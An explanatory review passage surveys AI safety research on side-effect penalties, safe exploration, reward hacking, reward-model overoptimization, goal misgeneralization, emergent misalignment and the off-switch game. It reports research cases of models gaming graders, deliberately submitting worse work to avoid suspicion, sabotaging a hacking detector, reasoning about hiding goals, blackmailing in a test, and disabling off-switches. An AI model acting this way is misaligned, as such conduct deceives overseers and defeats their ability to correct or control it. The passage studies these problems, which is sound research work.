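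Suppose the designer subtracts 3 points for each object whose condition at the end differs from its condition at the start. The direct route now scores 3 and the detour still scores 4, so the vase survives. Then a person in the room starts to eat a plate of sushi. Eaten sushi counts as a change, which lowers the detour's score to 1. If the robot can take the plate away with one extra step, it scores 3, so the penalty gives it an incentive to stop the person from eating. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, called this behavior interference and tested for it with sushi on a conveyor belt.

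The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot can leave it alone. But suppose the robot earns 10 points for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt before it falls off and breaks. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a change. The robot scores 7 if it rescues the vase and stops there, but 9 if it collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, even though this takes one extra step. Krakovna and colleagues called this behavior offsetting.

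Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, made the comparison at every step with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The robot is then penalized once for the rescue and gains nothing by undoing it. To count delayed damage, it also has to predict what will follow from each action. This version can still fail to prevent damage. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens a door to leave the house, where the wind will break a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no reason to close it.

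Doing nothing may not be safe. A robot driving on a winding road will crash if it does nothing, and compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car carries no penalty.

### Counting lost options

Besides a baseline, an impact penalty needs a measure of how large a change is. Counting damaged objects again requires the list that the designer wanted to avoid. One alternative is to penalize the robot if it can no longer return to its starting state. But then the penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. And if the task itself requires something irreversible, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, setting the kitchen on fire adds no further penalty.

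Amodei and colleagues also considered penalizing the robot's empowerment, so that it would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to use the water. They saw that this penalty would not work as written. Empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control what happens, not how large the effects are, so the choice of whether to press a button that cuts power to a million homes counts as only one bit. The penalty might also lead a robot to destroy a vase to remove its own option of breaking it later.

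Krakovna and colleagues' measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to all possible states:

d(x; b) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

Here x is the current state, b is the baseline state and N is the number of possible states s. In the simplest version, R(x; s) is 1 if the robot can get from x to s and 0 if it cannot. The room with the vase has 19 states. In nine of them the vase is intact and the robot is on one of the squares without the vase, and in the other ten the vase is broken and the robot can be on any square. Breaking the vase makes the nine intact states unreachable, so the penalty is 9/19, or about 0.47. If the designer multiplies this by 10, the direct route scores 1.3. The detour still scores 4, because the robot can walk back and so gets no penalty.

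This measure only partly reflects the size of the damage. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first puts roughly half of all states out of reach, breaking the second a further quarter, and breaking the tenth less than a thousandth. A robot that has already broken several would have little reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback.

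Relative reachability also penalizes only the loss of options. If someone is about to switch the robot off, doing nothing would leave it with no options, so disabling the switch can only add some and incurs no penalty. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, agents with a losses-only penalty did disable the switch.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, counts gains as well. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue but must stay able to achieve. In a later, simpler form, the penalty is

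λ × average of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

where Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could still expect from goal i after acting or after doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious it is. Suppose that putting flowers in the vase is worth 10 and standing by the left wall is worth 8. Breaking the vase reduces the first value to 0 and hardly affects the second, so the average change is 5. With λ at 1, the direct route scores about 1, and the detour wins. If the robot disables its off-switch, the two values rise from 0 to 10 and 8, an average change of 9, so resisting shutdown is expensive. The drawback is that helpful changes are expensive too. Repairing a broken vase costs as much as breaking one.

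The auxiliary goals don't have to be relevant to the task. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in their small test worlds. In their view, this worked because an agent's ability to achieve one goal usually goes along with its ability to achieve others. For example, a robot that has wrecked the factory's equipment is less able to achieve nearly any goal, including whatever its designers really wanted.

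In five gridworlds, AUP with planning avoided every bad behavior. Relative reachability, in its original form, failed two of the tests by disabling the off-switch and putting the rescued vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass too if it used their baseline and counted gains, so much of AUP's advantage probably came from those two choices.

### From gridworlds to SafeLife

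Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, had provided the first broad set of tests for such ideas. The paper covers eight safety problems, and each gridworld has a visible reward and a hidden score that measures what the designers want. In the side-effects world, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, while a slightly longer path leaves it movable. The DeepMind team trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. As expected, both collected high rewards and ignored what happened to the box, because nothing in their training penalized pushing it into the corner.

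Making the penalties work in larger worlds was harder. Relative reachability compares every state with every other, which is 361 pairs in the room with the vase and far too many in any realistic setting. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues rewarded agents for remaining able to do possible future tasks. The exact method avoided all side effects in the smaller worlds but ran out of memory in a puzzle with three boxes. In that puzzle, an approximation using a neural network caused about one side effect per game, compared with three without a penalty.

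*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Wainwright and Eckersley, offered a much larger world with billions of states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow, move and die. An agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, and the test measures how much it disturbs the green patterns, which don't affect its reward. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained AUP agents on four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. The table compares them with agents trained with the same learning algorithm, PPO, but no penalty.

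| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About equal |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

These are good results for a method that had worked only in toy worlds a year earlier, but they are uneven, and the agents were tested on the same levels they had trained on. If the penalty was too strong, the agent stopped moving. Turner and colleagues also tried the simple penalty on distance from the starting state. In the three tasks where little changed by itself, agents trained with this penalty were good at avoiding side effects but earned less reward than AUP agents. In the task with randomly appearing cells, they wandered and usually earned no reward.

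*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used SafeLife to train a separate "safety agent" that could transfer to new tasks, much like the learned impact regularizer that Amodei and colleagues had suggested. AUP later became part of a broader study, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

### Safe exploration

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try things whose results it can't foresee. Bad moves only lose some points in a video game, but they may destroy a helicopter. Designers can program the helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues thought that settings like a power grid have too many ways to fail for designers to write a rule against each one. They described safe exploration as probably the most studied problem on their list.

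Safe exploration differs from the side-effects problem because it arises even when the reward is exactly right. Leike and colleagues illustrated it with a robot that has to cross an island and breaks if it enters the water. The robot receives its distance from the water at every step, so it has enough information to avoid the water from the start. The learning algorithms A2C and Rainbow both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times, and neither could use the distance as a safety limit.

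Constrained reinforcement learning adds one. Each action has a reward and a separate cost, and the agent must maximize total reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit d. A common method trains the agent on

reward − λ × (cost − d)

and adjusts λ as it learns. While the cost is above the limit, λ rises and the agent becomes more careful. When the cost is below the limit, λ falls. The designer chooses how much harm is acceptable and doesn't have to guess how many points each accident should cost. For the island, the cost could be 1 for each step into the water, with a limit of 0.

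The best-known benchmark for these methods is Safety Gym, which Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei released at OpenAI in 2019. Simulated robots move to targets, press buttons and push boxes among obstacles such as vases, and the benchmark records reward and cost separately. Constrained learning still requires someone to define the cost, and an agent that starts out knowing nothing usually has to cause some accidents to learn what causes them.

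### What language models changed

Both problems assumed a learner that knew only what its reward and its mistakes had taught it about the world. Amodei and colleagues asked whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about them. A language model has already learned about the world from text, so it can predict that a vase will break or that a command will erase a disk without trying either. It can also follow an instruction such as "clean the office" without a list of everything it should leave alone. Amodei and colleagues had wanted to formalize "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints", and pretraining supplied much of the common sense this required.

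Krakovna and colleagues thought it unclear whether an agent could learn a general habit of avoiding side effects from human oversight, and expected a built-in penalty to be more reliable. Developers instead trained language models on human judgments of their outputs. Whether this training could teach such a habit hardly mattered for chatbots that only write text, because they don't handle physical objects that they could break.

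Side effects mattered again once developers gave language models tools. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues had imagined an agent that unnecessarily deletes files while removing a computer virus. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests whether coding agents delete unrelated files, corrupt data or weaken access controls while completing a harmless task. It calls such cases "harmful success" and warns that users, reassured by the finished task, may overlook the damage.

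*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and counted every change that the user had not authorized. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan", but Alice has sent two with that subject, so the agent should ask which one to forward. The models met the goal in 89.2 percent of runs. They made unauthorized changes in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of the successful ones.

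More than half of the runs with unauthorized changes involved ambiguous requests like this one. The models acted without asking in 38.8 percent of the ambiguous cases, although they were instructed to ask. On the clear requests, 4.1 percent of successful runs included an unauthorized change. An agent that forwards the wrong email presumably knows what forwarding does. It misjudges what the user has allowed, which it can't work out from general knowledge of the world.

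### Sandboxes and permissions

Developers now deal with these risks mostly by limiting what an agent can do. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes Progent, which gives each tool call only the access it needs, and POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to reverse. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets toolmakers label a tool "destructive", but the label is only advisory. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) treats irreversible actions taken without human confirmation, such as payments, as especially serious errors.

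Developers can also let an agent act in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no lasting harm. The ToolEmu benchmark uses a second language model to simulate the result of each tool call, so no real files are at risk. In an early test, even the safest agent made tool-related errors 23.9 percent of the time.

Most of these practices were on the 2016 list of remedies for unsafe exploration, which included practicing in simulation, staying within bounds where any harm is recoverable, and asking a person before a risky step. For software agents, safe exploration is therefore best described as absorbed into everyday engineering, though engineers seldom use the name.

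### Dormant or superseded

The status of impact measures is less clear. They have arguably been superseded, because language models learned which changes people mind, and permissions cover part of the rest. The office tasks provide some evidence for this. Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorized changes in 5.5 percent of runs and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 25.9 percent, so rates can differ nearly fivefold between models without any formal penalty. If the best models keep improving, there may be little need for impact measures.

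For now, the stronger argument is that this research is dormant. Amodei and colleagues wanted a robot to avoid damage "without manually specifying everything the robot should not disturb", and permissions are a manual specification. Each of the 201 office tasks needed its own written list of authorized changes, and writing one for every request a user might make isn't feasible. A permission can also be too broad. An agent that needs to delete some files in a folder can usually delete all of them.

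Nobody has shown that a general impact measure is impossible. Questions from 2020, such as what to compare an action with and how to estimate lost options without much computation, remain open, and the SafeLife results were encouraging. Researchers who work on agents still draw on the older papers. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which sorts agents' actions by reversibility, cites relative reachability, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's penalty to language-model agents. Both use ideas from impact measures for other purposes, however, and few people seem to be working on the original problem.

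## Reward hacking and distributional shift in language models

Research on side effects is mostly dormant, but reward hacking and distributional shift, two other problems from the 2016 list, became central to work on language models. Developers now report reward hacking in their most capable models. Distributional shift used to mean mainly that a system made mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, but researchers now worry more about which goals and values a model will act on in a new situation. The two problems are also connected, because a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks can start to behave badly elsewhere.

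### Six causes of reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues attributed reward hacking to six general causes rather than to careless designers, and examples of each cause have since appeared in language models.

One cause of reward hacking is that a reward can depend only on what a sensor or judge observes, so a cleaning robot can earn it by blinding itself to messes. Language models are often scored by automated graders that have no access to how the model got its answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

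Complexity is another cause of reward hacking. A more complex agent has more ways to exploit its reward, just as a larger program has more bugs. Today's coding agents work inside whole computer systems, which often contain the grading software. One training version of OpenAI's o3 found a hidden file called grader.py and added irrelevant code to its answer because the file checked for it.

Some rewards depend on concepts too abstract to write as a formula, so a neural network has to judge them, and it can be fooled. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. They first rewarded the auditor according to how concerning its findings were, and it learned to manufacture alarming ones. It did better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model. Rosu and Wang also had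 to include harmless models among the targets to keep false alarms rare.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies may pour bleach down the drain. Longer answers from a language model are often better, so a reward learned from human preferences can favor length. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) mention in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that they had seen trained models write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one.

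Feedback loops can gradually distort a reward. The 2016 example was an advertising system that shows popular ads in larger type, which makes them more popular still. A language model that grades itself creates a similar loop, because training changes how it grades as well as how it answers. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had a small Qwen model rate each of its own answers from 0 to 9 and used the rating as the reward. The 60 training runs produced very different models. In one, the model learned to announce that it had written "a full Band 10/10" answer. Zhong calls this a toy project, but it shows that such a loop can start in a simple setup.

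Finally, an agent can tamper with whatever computes its reward. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, described a case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It asked o3 to write a fast version of a short program. o3's code searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled a step the scoring software needed to measure time accurately.

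### Optimizing a learned reward too far

Gao and colleagues measured how Goodhart's law affects a reward model trained on people's judgments. Using people would have required a huge number of judgments, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's judgments. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

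The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favorite. A larger n puts more pressure on the proxy. Gao and colleagues measured the pressure by a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's outputs and the selected ones. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score R follows

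R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how fast the answers improve at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's mistakes offset that improvement. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true reward changes as follows, with approximate values of n.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | True reward R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Picking the best of 22,000 answers is no better than picking the best of six, even though the chosen answer has a much higher proxy score. For reinforcement learning, the formula is R(d) = d(α − β log d), with different values of α and β, and the true reward again rises and then falls as d increases.

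Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of any gain in the score is then a gain in quality, so quality keeps rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. In this case, reward hacking results from distributional shift in the reward model's inputs.

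Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it still held at 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Penalizing the model for moving far from the original, a common safeguard, worked no better than stopping training early. Retraining the proxy on fresh judgments looked more promising. Under the reinforcement learning formula, doing this over k equal stages would add βd log k of true reward if α and β stay the same.

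*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of the amount of data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes this as a gap in their work.

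Gao and colleagues also cautioned that their experiment used a gold reward model in place of human judges, so it left out the mistakes people make when they judge answers. They expected that their scaling laws might break down once models could manipulate the proxy on purpose, which the models they tested were too weak to do. Reasoning models are capable enough, and much of their reward comes from programs that check answers, so the 2022 curves are a poor guide to how far developers can safely optimize them.

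### Reward hacking in reasoning models

METR measured how often o3 tried to hack its tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, it did so in 39 of 128 runs, or about 30 percent. On a larger collection of mostly software tasks, it did so in 8 of 1,087 runs, or less than 1 percent. o3 could read the full scoring code in RE-Bench, which is a likely reason for the difference. Both counts include only the hacks that METR noticed.

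METR also asked o3 whether the user wanted this kind of cheating, and o3 answered no in all ten attempts. Amodei and colleagues had written that to the agent, a bug in its reward is "simply how the environment works". That was true of agents that knew nothing about their task except the score, but a language model can usually tell what the designer meant, so describing the task more clearly is not enough to stop it from hacking.

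Reward hacking does not show what a model has learned to aim for. In a companion post to their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that habitually skips difficult tests, hacking its reward without considering how it will be graded. They use "reward-seeking" for a more general tendency to work out what the grader rewards and act accordingly. A reward-seeking model can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behavior, and then nobody can tell it apart from a model that does what its developers intend.

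To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned the model on invented articles and textbooks that presented the new belief as fact, because a model given the belief in its prompt might not accept it or might suspect a test. They trained one copy on texts stating that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. They trained another copy on texts stating the reverse. If the first copy writes comprehensions 90 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, the "grader gap" is 70 percentage points. A model that followed only users' preferences would have a negative gap.

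Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew as training went on. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved. Training had therefore made the model more sensitive to graders specifically, not just to anyone in authority.

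Another test examined honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but its coding task then turned out to require that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that graders reward finishing the task | Told that graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In the left-hand column, the documents also described OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty, so the late version usually acted against its developers' wishes to satisfy the grader. The 9 percent figure isn't reassuring either, because it depended on a belief about grading that could change.

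These numbers come from one training run, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. OpenAI's customers never used these versions, which had not yet gone through safety training. Both sets of documents also mentioned honesty so often that they made the early version break fewer promises. However, the method passed a useful check. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards, and that version's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

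### From unfamiliar inputs to unintended goals

In 2016, distributional shift was mainly a problem of systems not knowing how to handle unfamiliar inputs. Amodei and colleagues described speech recognizers that were trained on clear recordings and made mistakes on noisy ones, often with high confidence. They also imagined a cleaning robot that had never seen a pet and tried to wash one with soap. They wanted systems to do well on new inputs and, when they could not, to recognize this and ask for help or act cautiously.

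One partial remedy, from statistics, was to reweight the training data. If noisy recordings make up 1 percent of the training data but 50 percent of what the system will hear in use, designers can count each noisy recording 50 times and each clear one about half a time to match the real mixture. This works poorly if there are very few noisy recordings, since everything the system learns about noise then depends on them. It also assumes that the right answer for a given input never changes, which designers can't test in advance. A more practical suggestion was to train on many kinds of data and hope that the system would cope with new kinds. Developers of language models took this much further by training on an enormous range of text.

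A system can also perform well in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. In a 2022 experiment, an agent learned a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran skillfully past it to the end. During training, getting the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward, so nothing had taught the agent the difference. A warning about unfamiliar inputs would have helped little, because the agent could still navigate the level well.

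In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for a pattern in such failures. They trained agents in more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 new environments. Salient features strongly influenced which goals the agents carried over.

In the coin game, developers can fix the problem by training on levels with coins in different places. Varying the training tasks works less well against reward-seeking. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward earns high reward in every new task that developers add, so training never penalizes the guessing.

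More varied training might even make matters worse. Suppose a developer reinforces 1,000 successful attempts. If they all come from one task, a trick that works only on that task can receive all 1,000 reinforcements. If they are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each such trick receives at most ten, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards could still receive all 1,000. *Physics of RL* makes this argument with a toy mathematical model, in which reward-seeking reasoning becomes dominant if the tasks are varied enough, even if it is very rare at first.

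In December 2026, Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, in which Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present a more general framework. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and they tested it on several training setups. The framework predicts, among other things, that with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. If this holds for the largest models, more varied training, a standard remedy for distributional shift, encourages a tendency that underlies much reward hacking.

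### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. The training also changed how the model answered open questions unrelated to code, which few people had expected. In about 20 percent of its answers to a selected set of these questions, the model misbehaved, for instance by giving harmful advice or arguing that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did this on the same questions.

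In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the same insecure code in the training examples but had the user request it for a computer security class. Training on these examples did not produce broad misalignment. The model trained on the original examples had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly harm a user, and not just how to write bad code.

A language model that learns to hack its rewards can also start to misbehave in ways that nobody rewarded. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic that they knew were vulnerable. One trick was to end the test program early with a code that signals success. After the model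 had learned to hack, they asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the tool 12 percent of the time. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding hostile ones in about half of its responses.

Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable worked better. It cheated as much as before, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent. This method, called inoculation prompting, uses the same principle as the security class, that what a model learns from an action depends partly on what the action means in context.

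Inoculation may hide some of the misalignment. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, reports that models trained with an explanation for their bad behavior seemed almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but often became misaligned again when a prompt resembled the original training. In a related experiment, researchers mixed harmful seafood recipes with normal recipes. The model behaved well in general but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even in unrelated contexts. Testers would not think to check for this unless they knew about the seafood recipes.

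Removing bad examples is not a reliable solution either. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied why a version of Google's Gemini resorted to blackmail in an artificial test. Its training data included answers written by another model, the teacher. Replacing the teacher's answers to a small set of prompts with a different model's answers removed the behavior, but deleting those prompts did not. They concluded that researchers still don't know exactly which examples transmit such traits.

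Good behavior can generalize too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas outside the training, and kept much of the improvement when people tried to provoke bad behavior. This is encouraging, but a reward-seeking model would also do well on the benchmarks if it recognized which behavior scored well.

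In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "the fundamental challenge of AI alignment is generalization". His main concern is whether a model will act on good values when its instructions conflict, when its situation is new, or when it believes nobody is watching. Developers mostly use two methods to make models do so, and Pachocki finds weaknesses in both. The first, rewarding good behavior, works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. In an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, AI agents respected a rule against manipulating people but took other actions clearly outside their task. The second method builds on the good conduct a model has already learned from text. Later training on very hard goals can undo this, because the model learns to reinterpret its good intentions to justify whatever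 achieves the goal.

Pachocki thinks researchers are unlikely to develop a satisfactory theory of generalization soon without help from more powerful AI. In the meantime, he thinks being able to check whether alignment methods worked is arguably more important than the methods themselves.

### How the 2016 expectations held up

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues correctly expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) write in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that the hacks have become more varied and sophisticated as models have improved, and that some have caused real incidents. Amodei and colleagues were also right to look for general causes, since all six apply to systems they had never seen.

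The paper does not discuss the possibility that learning to hack one task could change how a system behaves on unrelated ones. In its examples, the damage comes directly from pursuing the flawed reward, as when an advertising system loses money until somebody fixes it. The paper also classifies reward hacking as a problem of wrong objectives and distributional shift as a problem of faulty learning. This division is misleading for language models. A developer who uses flawed coding tests has chosen a wrong objective, but the worst consequences may appear in conversations or safety research, where nobody uses those tests.

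This makes preventing hacks during training more urgent, but the obvious method, penalizing hacks that an automated monitor detects, may teach the model to hack in ways the monitor misses. Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning carries a similar risk. Hu and colleagues propose storing what the model learns from hacks in a separate set of parameters, which developers delete after training. In their experiments, deleting these parameters also prevented hacks that the monitor had never detected. So far they have tried this only on small models with simple monitors. Both reward hacking and the generalization of goals remain unsolved.

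## Teaching machines what people want

Many reward hacks are possible because the reward leaves out something people care about. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so safety researchers have long hoped machines could learn it. Early proposals described machines that would study people and stay unsure of their own goals. Developers of language models chose the simpler method of training on people's judgments of the models' answers, and later on written principles as well.

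### Value specification in MIRI's agenda

The second of the three challenges in MIRI's 2014 agenda was to specify beneficial goals. Soares and Fallenstein imagined a very capable machine that tries to cure cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. Its designers meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", but what counts as bad depends on a shared culture that nobody can write as code. Nobody can write a rule for recognizing cats in photographs either, but programs learn to recognize them from labeled examples. Soares and Fallenstein thought a machine might learn values in a similar way.

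The agenda anticipates a problem with learning from labeled examples. Suppose designers label many scenes of happy people "good" and many scenes of suffering people "bad". The simplest rule that fits these labels may be that human-shaped things with happy faces are good, and a machine that learned this rule might build smiling dolls. To avoid this, the machine would have to notice that its examples never distinguished people from dolls, and ask which the designers meant. The agenda calls this "ambiguity identification".

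The machine also has to identify which questions are worth asking. For example, it matters a great deal whether the figures are real people but hardly at all whether there is a breeze. To tell the difference, the machine needs a model of the people it works for. Soares and Fallenstein considered inverse reinforcement learning a good start. This method infers the reward a person seems to be pursuing from their behavior.

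They also warned that a machine might work out what its designers intended and still not act on it. Similarly, people understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws in inverse reinforcement learning. First, the method can lead a robot to adopt people's goals as its own. A robot that watches people in the morning will learn that they want coffee, but it should not start wanting coffee itself. Second, the method assumes that people behave as if nobody were learning from them. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot poorly, because it never learns where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot is left on the heat.

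Their solution, which Stuart Russell helped to develop, is a game for two players that researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment, and at each step both receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. The robot's objective is always to maximize the human's reward, even while it is uncertain what that reward is.

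Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. In the paper's example, the human makes two items by hand, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes that paperclips are better and makes 90, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human gives up 0.04 in the first step and gains 3.2 in the second.

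*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyzes a limit on what a robot can learn by watching. Suppose one person drinks only tea, and another likes tea and coffee equally and makes tea half the time. A robot that considers both descriptions of its owner equally likely, and then sees the owner make tea, should raise the probability of "only tea" to two thirds. That evidence cannot justify a higher probability, however rational the owner is. An owner who wants the robot to understand their preferences better has to do something more informative than making tea.

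### The off-switch game

An assistance game can also give a robot a reason to let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a simple version in which a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

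Suppose the robot is deciding whether to book a holiday for its owner. The booking is worth 10 points if the owner would like it and −10 if not, and the robot estimates a 60 percent chance that the owner would. Booking at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average. If the robot waits, an owner who always chooses correctly will allow a good booking and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points on average. The robot therefore gains 4 points on average by leaving the switch alone.

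Real owners make mistakes, so the last column of the table shows what waiting is worth if the owner chooses wrongly 10 percent of the time.

| Robot's confidence that the booking is good | Book at once | Wait for a perfect owner | Wait for an owner who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The robot never loses by waiting for a perfect owner, but if the owner is right only 90 percent of the time, it should wait only while it is less than 90 percent sure itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot certain of what the human wants will defer only to a perfectly rational human. Refusing to defer is sometimes right, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and the toddler wants to switch it off. But a robot that is confident and wrong would ignore an adult for the same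 reason. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human mistakes.

Designers could make the robot more uncertain, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence justified was less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

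### A robot that can learn without deferring

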